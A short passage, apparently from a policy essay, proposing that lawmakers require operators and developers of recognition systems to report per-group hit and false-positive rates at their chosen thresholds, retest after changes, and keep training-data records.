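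Lawmakers should base the main obligation on a system's results for each group, and apply it to whoever sets the threshold as well as to the developer. Operators would report hits and false positives for each group at the threshold they use, along with the number of people tested, and repeat the test whenever they change the threshold, the camera or the software. Publishing each group's rates as well as the gap between them would reveal whether a system had become more equal by getting worse for everyone. Finding out why a gap exists, and whether more data could close it, would still require records of the training data.
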